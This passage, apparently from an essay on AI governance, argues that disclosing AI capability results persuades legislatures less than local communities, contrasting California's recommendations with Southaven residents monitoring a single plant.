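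This is good evidence that disclosure can influence policy without a local community, although California has so far produced recommendations rather than a new law. It was also responding mainly to events that had already happened. A capability result is most valuable before anyone has used the capability, when there are no victims or damage to point to. There is much less evidence that such results alone can persuade a legislature to act.

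A national public also has to divide its attention among many issues. The people of Southaven could focus on one plant, count its turbines and return to the same regulator month after month, while voters who worry about AI have to follow several companies whose models change every few months.
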